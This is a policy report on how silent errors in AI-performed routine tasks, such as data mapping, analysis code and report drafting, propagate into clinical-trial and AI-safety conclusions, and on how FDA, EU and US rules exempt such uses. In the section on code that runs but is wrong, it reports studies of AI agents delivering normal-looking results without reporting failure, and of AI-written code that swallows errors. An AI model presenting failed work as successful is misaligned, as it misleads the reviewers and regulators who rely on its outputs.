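# How AI errors in routine tasks reach scientific and safety conclusions

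## How routine tasks feed scientific and safety conclusions

Organisations that run scientific studies, review drugs or test AI systems now hand much of their routine work to AI, such as converting records from one format to another, writing analysis code, labelling data and drafting reports. Many of them class these tasks as operational, meaning that they treat the work as support for a study or decision and not as part of it. Yet other people build on the output. One person converts the records, another computes an average from them, a third writes the average into a report, and a regulator reads the report. This chain of steps from raw data to a decision is called a pipeline, and a finding or decision that relies on the output of an earlier step is called a downstream conclusion. An error in the first step can reach the conclusion even if everyone after it does their work correctly.

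AI safety assessments have the same structure. To find out whether its new model could help an attacker, a laboratory runs the model on a large set of test questions, and scripts collect, score and average the answers before anyone writes that the model is safe to release. A clinical trial is a better first example, though, because its steps are standard, regulators have written most of them down, and drug companies have begun to describe publicly which ones they give to AI.

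### From patient record to regulator

In a hypothetical trial, a company tests a drug for anaemia on 400 patients, half of whom get a placebo. The outcome is the twelve-week change in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

Before the first patient arrives, someone has to build the electronic forms for the hospitals' data. CTTI's *Emerging Programs AI Workgroup Meeting #5* (2025), a summary of a discussion among trial companies, regulators and academics, describes how the company Lindus Health uses AI agents for part of this. A study designer types a rule in plain language, such as when a question should appear, and an agent turns it into the form's logic. Slight changes in phrasing can lead to different logic, so a person at Lindus has to review each configuration before it goes live. In the anaemia trial, a misread rule could hide the question about blood transfusions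 for some of the patients without triggering an error message, and no later step could recover the missing answers.

At trial sites, AI scribes that write up patient visits and AI that drafts accounts of side effects are already common, according to Leibowitz (2026) in *Where AI Appears In Clinical Trials*. Staff then copy details from the notes into the case report form, the trial's official record for each patient. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, had Llama 3.1 8B, a small and by now old language model, do this copying from German notes on prostate cancer patients, with 61 fields to fill for each. On ten patients held back for testing, the model's entry contradicted the checked value in 8.6% of fields. It entered one diagnosis date as 1 January 1901, a placeholder, and changed another from August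 2009 to January 2009. A simple range check would catch the first error but not the second, which is a plausible date. About 7.5% of the hospital staff's own routine entries for the same ten patients also needed correction. Current models are much stronger, so the kinds of mistakes are more informative here than the rate.

The records then go through data mapping, which converts them from one set of fields, codes or units into another. For trials that support a US drug application, the usual target is the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), a standard set of tables with separate ones for demographics, adverse events, laboratory results and so on. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2025), explains in its guide to study data that a conversion generally matches every item as the hospital collected it to an item in the standard. Programmers have traditionally done this by reading an annotated copy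 of the form and writing scripts, a process that *Automated mapping of electronic data capture fields to SDTM* describes as labour-intensive and often non-repeatable.

In *Closing the Loop*, Belligoli, Weberpals and Flores Lopez (2026) instead have a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, propose the mapping, and they describe the errors they expect. A haemoglobin result can be labelled g/L when the number is in g/dL, a tenfold difference. A rule that assigns each measurement to a phase of the trial can work for typical patients but fail for those measured on the day treatment began. In the anaemia trial, that measurement may well be the baseline for every later comparison.

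Programmers use the SDTM tables to derive the analysis datasets, which follow a separate standard, the Analysis Data Model (ADaM). These datasets hold variables computed from the collected data, such as the change from baseline, a filled-in value for a missed visit, or a flag for who counts as treated. *Utilizing AI for Automated Conversion of ADaM™ Specifications to R Code* (Ehmann and Offenbecker) describes work at the drug company GSK that uses AI to turn written specifications for such datasets into code. At Merck, Xia and Du (2026) use a language model to convert analysis datasets from acquired studies to the company's format.

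A single character in the code can matter at this step. One FDA definition of treatment-emergent side effects begins with any adverse event after the first dose. If the records hold only dates and the code keeps only events dated later than the first dose, the safety tables will omit every reaction from the first day of treatment. Using >= instead of > in the date comparison would keep those reactions in the tables.

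More code turns the analysis datasets into the tables, figures and listings of the final report. *Friction to Flow* (Attri and Becker, 2026) presents a system from the software company SAS that uses a language model for the whole process from raw data to these tables. A typical mistake is a wrong denominator. If 12 of the 200 patients on the drug have a serious side effect, the rate is 6%, but a program that divides by all 400 patients in the trial prints 3%. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) cites published corrections showing that errors in denominators, subgroups and arithmetic have remained in materials for cancer drug advisory committees.

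The clinical study report describes the tables in prose. Merck (2025) announced in a press release that its AI drafting platform had cut the average time for a fully human-reviewed first draft from 180 hours to 80, and had halved errors in categories that include data and messaging. The release gives no error counts. If the figure is right, AI made this task more accurate but left half the errors in those categories. A mistake at this step could be a sentence that reports no meaningful difference in liver tests when the table below it shows one.

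At the end of the pipeline, a regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug, to whom and with what warnings. *As FDA pushes agency-wide generative AI* (Buntz, 2025) reports on the agency's plans for its own staff to use AI, and FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program Annual Assessment 2025* (2026) lists a project that developed and validated language-model methods for detecting adverse events. Such a tool could miss a cluster of side effects. Even with perfect tools, reviewers would still be working with data that contains any errors made earlier. The FDA therefore wants them to be able to trace each result back through the analysis datasets and the standard tables to the patient's form, and it asks companies for the source code behind the analysis datasets and the main efficacy results. FDA reviewers have called traceability one of the most problematic issues in any data conversion.

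### Why code that runs can be wrong

Some errors stop the work, such as a program crash or a missing file that keeps the next step from starting. For example, the FDA's intake software automatically checks for required dataset files and rejects submissions that lack them. These errors cause delays but seldom mislead anyone, because somebody has to fix them before the work can produce a result.

A silent error is a mistake that raises no warning and leaves output that looks normal, such as a reversed group label, a wrong unit, or a dropped row. The FDA's guide contains an example that doesn't involve AI. Companies have submitted data in which each patient's identifier appeared to be the same in every table, but the actual entry had extra zeros in some of them. Software then fails to match those patients across tables, and depending on how a programmer wrote the merge, they may be missing from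 the combined table. The agency says misuse of this identifier is a common error that often forces companies to resubmit their data.

An analysis can run without an error message and still give a wrong result, because the computer checks only whether it can carry out each instruction on the data it has, not whether the instruction answers the researcher's question. For example, it can average a column in which half the values are in g/L and half in g/dL, and the average will look as precise as a correct one.

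Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, give a clean case. They asked an AI agent to put two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged them without stating which row belonged with which, so the software paired every row of one list with every row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. In another run, a merge lost a whole year of data because one of the two tables had no entry for it. Yan and colleagues went through 580 runs in which one such agent had scored zero on data-analysis tests, and in 405 of them the agent had delivered a normal-looking result without reporting any failure. (That is a share of failures. It is not the rate at which the agent fails.)

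The same thing happens outside the laboratory sciences, in official statistics. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) had AI agents write programs to retrieve figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. In the best of four set-ups, 87 programs ran, but 18 of them gave a wrong answer. Seven had the wrong unit, six returned a table of the wrong shape, three filtered for the wrong records and two had wrong values.

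Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, trace errors in AI-generated analyses to both the user's request and the model's generation. Requests in plain language tend to leave open which records to include or exclude, what to group by and which formula to use, so the model has to make these choices, often without telling the user. For example, "the average haemoglobin change in treated patients" could cover everyone who received a dose or only those who finished the course, and either calculation would run without an error. A model can also misread a clear request.

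AI-written code may also hide errors that would otherwise stop a program. When a step fails, a program normally raises an exception, which stops it unless the code handles the exception. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-written code, describes a tendency of such code to catch exceptions and continue in a degraded state that the output does not show. In the anaemia trial, a program might fail to read the entry "11,2" as a number because of the comma, record a blank and continue. The average would then omit that patient without warning, whereas a crash would have revealed the problem.

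### Random and systematic errors

How much harm a silent error does depends on whether it pushes the answer in one direction. Suppose the anaemia drug truly raises haemoglobin by 1 g/dL more than placebo does, and that individual changes vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 200 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference, roughly its typical distance from the truth, is

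$$\sqrt{2 \times 1.5^2 / 200} = 0.15.$$

If staff mistype values at random, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the typing errors, the expected difference is still 1. The standard error rises to $\sqrt{2 \times (1.5^2 + 0.5^2)/200}$, or about 0.16. Random errors like these add noise, which a larger trial reduces.

A systematic error shifts the estimate itself. Suppose the placebo group gained nothing on average. In the drug group, 160 patients gained 1.25 on average and the other 40 gained nothing and stopped early, so the group's average gain was 1. The last blood tests of those 40 are in a separate table for early withdrawals, and a careless merge leaves them out. The program then reports a benefit of 1.25 instead of 1. With four times as many patients, the standard error would halve, but the estimate would still be 1.25.

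Randomly mislabelling which patients received a drug and which received a placebo pulls the measured difference between the groups towards zero. If a program swaps the labels at random for a share $p$ of the patients in two equal groups, the expected difference becomes $(1-2p)$ times the true one. Swapping 5% turns a benefit of 1 into 0.9, and swapping everybody turns it into an apparent harm of the same size. Shrinking the difference is a nuisance when measuring a benefit, but it can be dangerous when measuring a side effect, because it makes the drug look safer.

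Errors in scripts tend to be systematic because a script applies the same rule to every record, whether a person or a language model wrote it. When an AI makes the error, asking it again may not help much. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared repeated attempts by coding agents at the same software bugs and found that when an agent failed silently, its wrong fixes were nearly identical from run to run. Different models also shared blind spots. On about half of the tasks where GPT-5 or Llama 4 failed silently, both did. On sixteen tasks, only one of the four models in the study failed this way, so a second model can sometimes catch the error. Bug fixes are not trial data, and newer models will fail on other tasks, but the same reasoning applies. Nachbar and colleagues, for instance, generated five answers for each medical note and kept the majority answer, which removes occasional errors but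 not a misreading that the model makes consistently.

### The dispute over operational tasks

Several risk frameworks exempt operational uses of AI or put them in their lowest tier, and people disagree about whether they should. Supporters of the light-rules view say they should, because routine tasks are numerous and mostly harmless, people made the same mistakes before AI, and existing quality control is there to catch them. Supporters of the use-based view would make rules stricter or looser depending on what the output feeds into, so a mapping script would face different requirements for a trial's main outcome than for an internal dashboard. Leibowitz, a lawyer who works on trial contracts, leans this way when she writes that concern rises where AI used for operational efficiency affects patient safety or the reliability of results. Supporters of the pipeline view would check the whole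 chain from data to decision whether a person or a model did the work, arguing that a dropped row does the same damage either way. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how often such errors have changed a conclusion, how often AI makes them, whether reviewers catch them, and whether anyone can grade thousands of small tasks by use at a cost organisations will bear.

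## What current AI rules exempt, and on what conditions

A draft from the FDA exempts AI that drug companies use for "operational efficiencies", and the European Union's AI Act lets developers take tools for narrow or preparatory tasks out of its high-risk category. Both exemptions for routine uses have conditions that, read strictly, would bring much data mapping back under the rules. However, the organisation that wants the exemption first judges whether its use meets those conditions.

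### The FDA's exclusion for operational efficiencies

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It sets out seven steps for showing that a model's output can be trusted. A company defines the question it wants to answer, then the context of use, which is the model's specific role in answering it. It rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the output and how bad a wrong decision would be, and higher risk should mean stricter tests. It then plans and runs the tests, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough.

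The FDA exempts the use of AI in drug discovery and for operational efficiencies (such as internal workflows, resource allocation, and drafting or writing a regulatory submission). The exemption covers only uses that do not "impact" patient safety, the quality of the drug or how reliable the results of a laboratory or clinical study are.

The FDA mentions neither data mapping nor analysis code in that clause or in its examples of uses within scope, although some of the examples come close. These include integrating data from sources such as clinical studies, registries and genetic databases to understand a disease better, processing and analysing large sets of data to assess outcomes, and processing reports of side effects from drugs already on the market. A company that has a language model merge laboratory tables from two hospitals is integrating data, but to prepare a trial's dataset,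 not to understand a disease. The example about assessing outcomes fits better, because someone has to process the laboratory records in the anaemia trial to get the outcome.

AI-written code fits the framework less well. The FDA works through two examples, a model that predicts which patients can safely go home after a dose and a model that checks images of vials for the right fill level. In both, the decision uses the model's output directly. When a language model writes code to merge datasets, that code produces the data. The FDA also suggests describing the model's architecture, parameters and training data, most of which a company using a commercial language model doesn't know. The FDA may ask for much less when the risk is low, but a coding task that determines a trial's main result isn't low-risk.

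### Who decides whether a task affects the results

To decide whether the exclusion applies, a company has to know whether its use of AI affects the reliability of the results. The risk rating in the FDA's third step would help answer that, but a company reaches that step only after deciding that its use is in scope.

The merge that left out the anaemia patients who stopped early overstated the drug's benefit. Beforehand, the lead programmer could have classed it in good faith as an internal workflow. A test would have shown the distortion, but under this guidance a company has no reason to test a task it considers exempt.

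How serious the problem is depends on what "impact" means. It could mean that the results would change if the AI's output were wrong. A company could then tell whether a use is in scope without testing anything. A data merge would be in scope because a bad merge changes the average, and so would nearly all the mapping and code behind a trial's main outcomes. But if "impact" means that an error is likely to change the results despite all later checks, a company that trusts its quality control can exempt almost everything. The draft allows both readings. The stricter one seems more faithful to it, because the FDA defines model risk as the possibility that an output leads to a wrong decision. But the looser one means less work for the company, which is the first to decide which reading to use.

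The FDA encourages companies that are unsure about scope to contact it early. This helps when a use looks doubtful, but companies have no reason to contact the FDA about an error they haven't noticed. The scope clause also contains no request that companies record why they treated a use as exempt. Such a request would only be a recommendation, since FDA guidance isn't binding.

If an AI-written sentence in a regulatory submission contradicts the table of liver tests below it, the description is wrong but the results in the table are as reliable as before. Read literally, the condition on reliability of results might not cover this error. The condition on patient safety probably would, but a company could easily miss that if it stopped reading at "drafting/writing a regulatory submission" in the list of exempt examples.

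The exclusion removes only the extra assessment of the AI. Exempt tasks are still subject to the FDA's other expectations, such as those on standardised data and traceability.

### The status of the draft and the January 2026 principles

The FDA doesn't appear to have finalised the guidance. The agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in June 2026, and the health department's guidance library still listed it as one in July. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency has since lost its commissioner, its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, a contact listed on the draft, told the outlet it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work.

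Since 16 November 2026, the FDA (2026) has written "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order told federal agencies to switch. Both terms refer to the same technology. According to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*, a notice from the professional society for regulatory staff, the change extends to policy documents. A final version of the guidance would presumably use the new term, so anyone looking for it should also search for "super intelligence".

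The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, have agreed on ten short principles, with no exemption for operational uses. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) covers AI that companies use to generate or analyse evidence at any stage from laboratory studies to manufacturing. Under the principles, checks should be proportionate to the context of use and the model's risk. Companies should document where data came from, how they processed it and what analytical decisions they made, in enough detail for someone else to trace and verify the work. They should also assess the whole system, including how people work with the AI.

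Mapping is a processing step, and analysis code contains many analytical decisions, such as which patients to count. These principles therefore fit the errors in the anaemia trial better than the FDA's scope clause does. But they are much vaguer. They set no thresholds or procedures, so a company couldn't learn from them how thoroughly to test an AI-written merge. The regulators present them as a foundation for later standards.

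### The four exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers far more than medicine. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned uses to uses with minimal or no risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside conformity assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in recruitment, public benefits, policing and asylum. High-risk systems must meet requirements for accuracy and human oversight, among others.

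Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the developer, take a system on the Annex III list out of the high-risk category. It has to meet at least one of these conditions:

1. The system performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
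4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their reliability or their performance at work, can't use any of the four.

Data mapping is almost a textbook example of a narrow procedural task. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) extends this to tools that change the format, structure or presentation of data. On these passages alone, a tool that reads payslips and fills in the income field of a benefits application looks exempt.

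Elsewhere in the guidelines, however, the Commission wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. When several AI systems produce joint outputs that materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission would assess them as one system, and a module that would be exempt alone loses its exemption. A procedural function linked to a high-risk system stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" the examination of a case. The income field from a payslip reader feeds the examination of a benefits claim, so if an AI that scores eligibility reads that field, the payslip reader becomes part of a high-risk system. The law firm Freshfields describes the remaining exemption as a limited carve-out.

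On this point the guidelines come close to the use-based view, since they treat the same conversion tool differently depending on what its output feeds into. But their main passage on combined systems concerns several AI systems working together. If the payslip reader passed the income figure to an ordinary spreadsheet formula or a clerk instead, a misplaced decimal point would harm the applicant just as much, though it is much less clear that the tool would lose its exemption.

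The exemption for preparatory tasks covers indexing, searching, processing and linking. To decide whether a task is preparatory, the Commission looks at its role in the decision and its "proximity to the final human decision". Proximity is a poor guide to how much damage an error can do. In the anaemia trial, the laboratory records are converted several steps before the regulator's decision, but a tenfold unit error in one hospital's records would pass through all of those steps. The preamble partly addresses this problem by requiring that a preparatory task's possible impact on the later assessment be very low. A provider who followed this requirement couldn't exempt a tool merely because it runs early.

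Error rates are not directly part of the test. The Commission writes that there is no separate assessment of significant risk beyond the four conditions, which concern what the provider intends the system to do. One of its examples is a tool that files visa documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and "supporting evidence". The tool can be exempt if, among other things, it doesn't filter out or hide documents. If it sometimes put an employer's letter in the wrong folder and the caseworker didn't see it, the effect on the applicant would be much the same as if the tool had hidden the letter. But the provider never intended the tool to hide anything, so the mistake wouldn't obviously change its classification.

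A provider also can't get the exemption by adding a human reviewer. The Commission writes that human involvement can't change a system's purpose and therefore doesn't affect whether it falls under Annex III. Human involvement can at most help show that a task is procedural or preparatory. The guidelines therefore give little support to the argument that rules can be light because a person will check the output.

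### Drafting and coding under the EU rules

Whether an AI drafting tool is exempt depends partly on who writes first. If a caseworker has finished an assessment and AI makes the text clearer, the tool can be exempt because it improves a completed human activity, provided it doesn't produce a materially different result. If AI writes the first draft and a caseworker edits it, there is no completed human activity to improve. The provider might still call the draft preparatory, but only if it supplies general information, such as the relevant legal provisions. A draft that recommends an outcome or evaluates the case doesn't qualify.

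AI-written code may escape the high-risk rules altogether. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the European Commission says ordinary software doesn't meet this definition. If a benefits office has a coding assistant write a script that rejects any claim above an income limit, the script arguably isn't an AI system, because it applies a fixed rule. The coding assistant is an AI system, but its developer may never have intended it for judging benefit claims. If the script uses > where the law requires >=, it could wrongly decide thousands of claims without either program being high-risk.

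The rules for general-purpose tools are a little stricter than that suggests. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines would treat those uses as part of the tool's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, adds that a user who puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use may take on the provider's obligations. In the benefits office, that would matter more for a chatbot that evaluates claims than for one that writes the script.

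Unlike the FDA's draft, the EU rules require providers who claim an exemption to record which condition applies and why, and to register the system in an EU database, before putting it on the market. Authorities can ask for this assessment at any time, overrule it, and fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Someone who suspects that a payslip reader is making errors can therefore at least find out that its provider claimed an exemption.

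These guidelines are not final either. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and in September its help page for the Act, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described formal adoption as a future step. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, writes that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) doesn't mention adoption in its account of the November meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act. Even the final version won't be legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

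The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for Annex III uses, but EU lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

### What the Act does not reach

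Article 6(3) doesn't apply to most of the tasks in this report, because it exempts only systems on the Annex III list. That list is exhaustive, and most of it concerns decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire or who gets a benefit, though it also covers critical infrastructure. It doesn't include analysing drug trials, compiling official statistics or testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The product route doesn't cover these tasks either, since it includes medical devices but not medicines.

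Many governments raise pensions in line with a consumer price index. An AI tool that sorts price records for that index isn't listed as high-risk, although an error there could change millions of payments, while a tool that evaluates whether one person qualifies for a public benefit normally is.

Article 2(6) separately excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, from the Act if they are developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This would cover a model that a university builds only to label cell images, but not a general chatbot that a biologist uses to merge two datasets, because its developer didn't make it solely for research. The chatbot remains under the Act, but this changes little for the biologist in practice. Merging research data isn't an Annex III use, so the high-risk rules don't apply to it.

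A separate chapter of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate their models for safety. But that chapter doesn't assign risk levels to the scripts and AI graders that developers use in these evaluations.

### Two American tests of influence

A memorandum from the White House budget office, issued in April 2025, governs US federal agencies' own use of AI. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. For such uses, agencies must test the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment and continue monitoring.

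An AI tool that handles one step in a pipeline will have difficulty meeting the "principal basis" test. Bilodeau describes Elsa, a language model that FDA staff can use for support tasks such as summarising reports. If Elsa left a cluster of side effects out of a summary, and the reviewer also had the full tables, the agency could reasonably call the tables the principal basis for its decision. Yet the reviewer might never have looked at the table showing the cluster, because the summary didn't mention it. A mapping tool is even further from meeting the test, since officials base their decision on the average rather than on the converted records behind it.

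Colorado's AI law, as the legislature passed it in 2024, used a wider test. It covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a person in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. To count as a substantial factor, an AI output had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering its outcome. A wrong income figure on a loan application can do both. But the law, much like the EU's, excluded systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and the developer of a tool that only copies the figure could rely on that exclusion. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 while debate about rewriting it continued, so the 2024 wording serves here as an example of drafting, not as a guide to companies' present duties.

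The table applies each text to the three tasks. Where a text doesn't name a task, the entry gives the most natural reading.

| Text | Mapping data | Writing analysis code | Drafting reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft, 2025 | Not named. In scope if it affects the reliability of study results, which the company judges first | Same condition, but the framework suits predictive models better | Named as exempt, unless it affects patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of results |
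| EMA and FDA principles, 2026 | Companies should document it as a processing step | Companies should document the analytical decisions in it | Not named |
| EU AI Act, for drug trials and other research | Not an Annex III use | Not an Annex III use | Not an Annex III use |
| EU AI Act, for Annex III uses such as benefit claims | Can be exempt as a narrow procedural task, but not if it forms part of a combined system that influences the decision | A script with fixed rules is arguably not an AI system, and the assistant that wrote it may not be high-risk | Polishing a finished human text can be exempt. Recommending an outcome is not |
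| US federal memorandum, 2025 | Rarely a principal basis for a decision | Rarely a principal basis for a decision | High-impact if officials rely mainly on the draft for a significant decision |
| Colorado law, 2024 wording | Can alter an outcome, but probably exempt as a narrow procedural task | Not named | Covered if the draft can alter a consequential decision about a person |

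## The case for light rules on operational uses

Drug industry groups welcomed the FDA's exclusion for operational efficiencies, and some asked the agency to go further. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) summarises several of the more than 100 comments on the draft. The biotechnology lobby group BIO supported the exclusion. It also asked the FDA to state that companies needn't submit a credibility plan or report for any AI with little or no risk, so that the use of credible models "is encouraged and not delayed unnecessarily". That would lighten the rules even for some uses the draft covers. The drug lobby group PhRMA asked the agency to say that the excluded uses are outside its authority.

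Other commenters mainly asked for clearer boundaries. CHPA (2025), which represents makers of over-the-counter medicines, asked for examples of low-, medium- and high-risk uses, and for clearer documentation rules when a company uses a purchased model for low-risk work. ACRO (2025), the association of contract research firms, noted that the draft doesn't specify how to rate linked models, where one model's output is another's input. It wants companies to choose whether to rate each model or the whole chain, and to explain why. The choice matters a lot for pipelines, because a model that only converts laboratory units looks harmless if the company rates it apart from the model that computes the trial's result.

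### The Duke meeting's three levels

The Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic organisation that runs trials, held a meeting in January 2026 on AI in late-stage trials and studies of drugs already on the market. Participants came from universities, health systems, regulators, drug companies, technology firms and patient groups. According to the meeting brief, *AI in Clinical Development* (2026), they thought slow governance, poor incentives and fear of inspections now hold AI back more than its performance does.

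The brief sorts uses into three levels. Drafting, summarising and routing work between people are low-risk and need only "lightweight assurance". Uses that inform a trial's operations or analyses are intermediate, and companies should validate the elements that are critical to quality. Uses that directly affect how a trial determines its outcomes, its conclusions about cause and effect, or decisions facing patients are high-risk and need rigorous validation. Participants said that failing to distinguish these levels was a key cause of excess validation, late adoption and prolonged pilot projects, particularly for low-risk tools. The brief gives no figures for the wasted hours or the length of the delays, so this claim rests on the experience of people in the field.

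The low rating is easy to defend for some tools in the brief, such as language models that search health records for patients who might join a trial. If a model overlooks eligible patients, recruitment slows and the sample may become less representative. But the search happens before anyone assigns patients to the drug or the placebo, so its mistakes don't by themselves favour either group.

Data mapping and analysis code are harder to place, and neither appears in the brief. Both inform analyses, which suggests the intermediate level, though code that derives the main outcome could well belong in the highest. Baser (2026), in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, a review of AI in health economics, divides tasks differently, into clerical and inferential layers that Baser thinks need different governance. The clerical layer includes code drafting, data extraction and document assembly, because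 someone can check the answers. The inferential layer includes choosing which patients to study and deriving outcomes. But one program can belong to both layers. In the anaemia trial, the code that flags who counts as treated is a drafting task for the programmer who requests it, and it also defines the group whose average the regulator will read.

The brief's most debatable low-risk example is the first-pass analysis of data from wearable sensors, including the search for early signs of harm. Suppose each of the 400 patients in the anaemia trial wore a wristband that recorded their heart rate every minute for twelve weeks. That would produce about 48 million readings, too many for any team to read. If an AI picks out 200 episodes for a doctor to review, a false alarm takes the doctor a few minutes, but nobody reviews a dangerous episode that the AI misses. Supporters can fairly reply that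 without the AI nobody would have found it either. That reply holds as long as the wristband adds to the usual safety checks, but not if the trial team schedules fewer clinic visits because the dashboard shows few alerts.

The volume of output also led the participants to conclude that human review of every AI output is "not feasible at scale", as the brief puts it. The brief still keeps a role for human oversight. It suggests that people review only the riskier or more uncertain outputs and that additional AI agents supervise the ones doing the work, though it acknowledges that the added agents could make the whole system more fragile.

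### Drafting help as word processing

In *Practical considerations for using AI in analyzing clinical data*, Hogan Lovells lawyers who advise drug companies compare an AI drafting assistant to "an advanced word processing aid" when it drafts cover letters and background sections, summarizes study reports that people wrote by traditional methods, or checks that a filing is complete. They say such uses often fall within the FDA's exclusion.

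The comparison with a word processor holds only if the company uses the AI solely for these purposes and qualified people critically review the text, edit it and take ownership of it. The lawyers also recommend a documented risk assessment and warn that it can be difficult to separate a drafting assistant from a tool that analyses data. These conditions matter because an AI, unlike a word processor, can add a sentence about liver tests that nobody typed.

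Hogan Lovells also explains why strict rules could amount to a ban. Companies have to show that the electronic systems behind their regulatory records are reliable, traditionally by validating the whole system. The firm considers this extraordinarily difficult, if not impossible, for a general-purpose commercial language model, because the vendor decides when to update the model, the same prompt can produce different answers, and the customer can't inspect the model's reasoning. A company that had to meet this standard before using a model to draft a cover letter would write the letter without it.

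One could make a similar argument for AI-written code. Hogan Lovells contrast AI tools that interpret patient data with ordinary statistical programs, whose code an FDA statistician can read and rerun. If a language model writes such a program, the statistician can still inspect it, even though the model is opaque. A company could then reasonably check the program instead of the model.

### Limited time for validation

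Hours spent validating a drafting tool are hours taken from other checks. Suppose a company has 1,000 hours to validate 50 uses of AI, five of which feed a trial's main outcomes. If it treats all 50 alike, each gets 20 hours. If it spends two hours on each of the 45 less important uses, it has 182 hours for each of the other five. Advarra's *Operationalizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Clinical Research* (2026), a white paper from a company that sells services to trials, calls equal treatment of all AI "both inefficient and unsafe". In this example, equal treatment could be unsafe because it leaves far less time to check the five uses that matter most. To divide its time unequally, though, the company needs to know in advance which five those are.

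Clinical trials have long used uniform checking. In source data verification, staff compare entries in the trial's forms with patients' medical records, often checking every entry. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a scoping review, cites estimates that this accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's costs.

The best evidence that much of this money is wasted comes from a trial of treatments for severe COVID-19. The trial had replaced verification with a short daily checklist, central monitoring and, at some hospitals, automatic transfer of laboratory results. After enrollment closed, one of its funders insisted on verification. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* that staff rechecked the records of 333 of the 1,111 patients and changed 1,234 of 340,532 fields, or 0.36%. They moved nine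 recovery dates by a median of two days and found two side effects that the trial had missed, but no result or conclusion changed. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or almost 50 hours and $5,000 for each changed field.

That is a strong case against checking everything equally, but a weaker one for leaving AI tasks alone, because the trial's designers had worked hard to get the data right the first time. Verification also goes no further than the form, so it would miss a bad unit conversion or a faulty merge later in the pipeline.

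### The error rates of manual work

Supporters of light rules often say that critics should compare AI with a tired clerk rather than with perfection. Clerks do perform poorly in some cases. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The last column of the table applies these rates to a hypothetical trial of 400 patients with 200 fields each.

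| Method | Pooled error rate | Wrong fields out of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A person finds values in medical records and copies them | 6.57% | about 5,300 |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | about 590 |
| One person types in values from a form | 0.29% | about 230 |
| Two people type them in and someone resolves the differences | 0.14% | about 110 |

Error rates in individual studies of record copying ranged from 0.7% to almost 28%, so the pooled figure is only a rough guide, but it is close to the rate in the German prostate cancer records, where 7.5% of routine entries by hospital staff needed correction. People who extract data from published papers may do worse. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimated error rate of about 30% for one person working alone, regardless of experience, though that figure counts any small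 discrepancy as an error.

In several direct comparisons, AI does at least as well as people. Baser cites one with 12,814 extractions from 107 trials, in which the model was right 96.2% of the time, people 95.3%, and people with the model's help 97.9%. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* found that AI-assisted reviewers of medical records were faster than unaided ones and at least as accurate. The paper suggests this is because reviewers searching many notes under time pressure may stop at the first plausible value or miss a mention, whereas the AI shows them the candidate values. But results vary with the tool and the material. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, AI-assisted extraction averaged only 73% accuracy.

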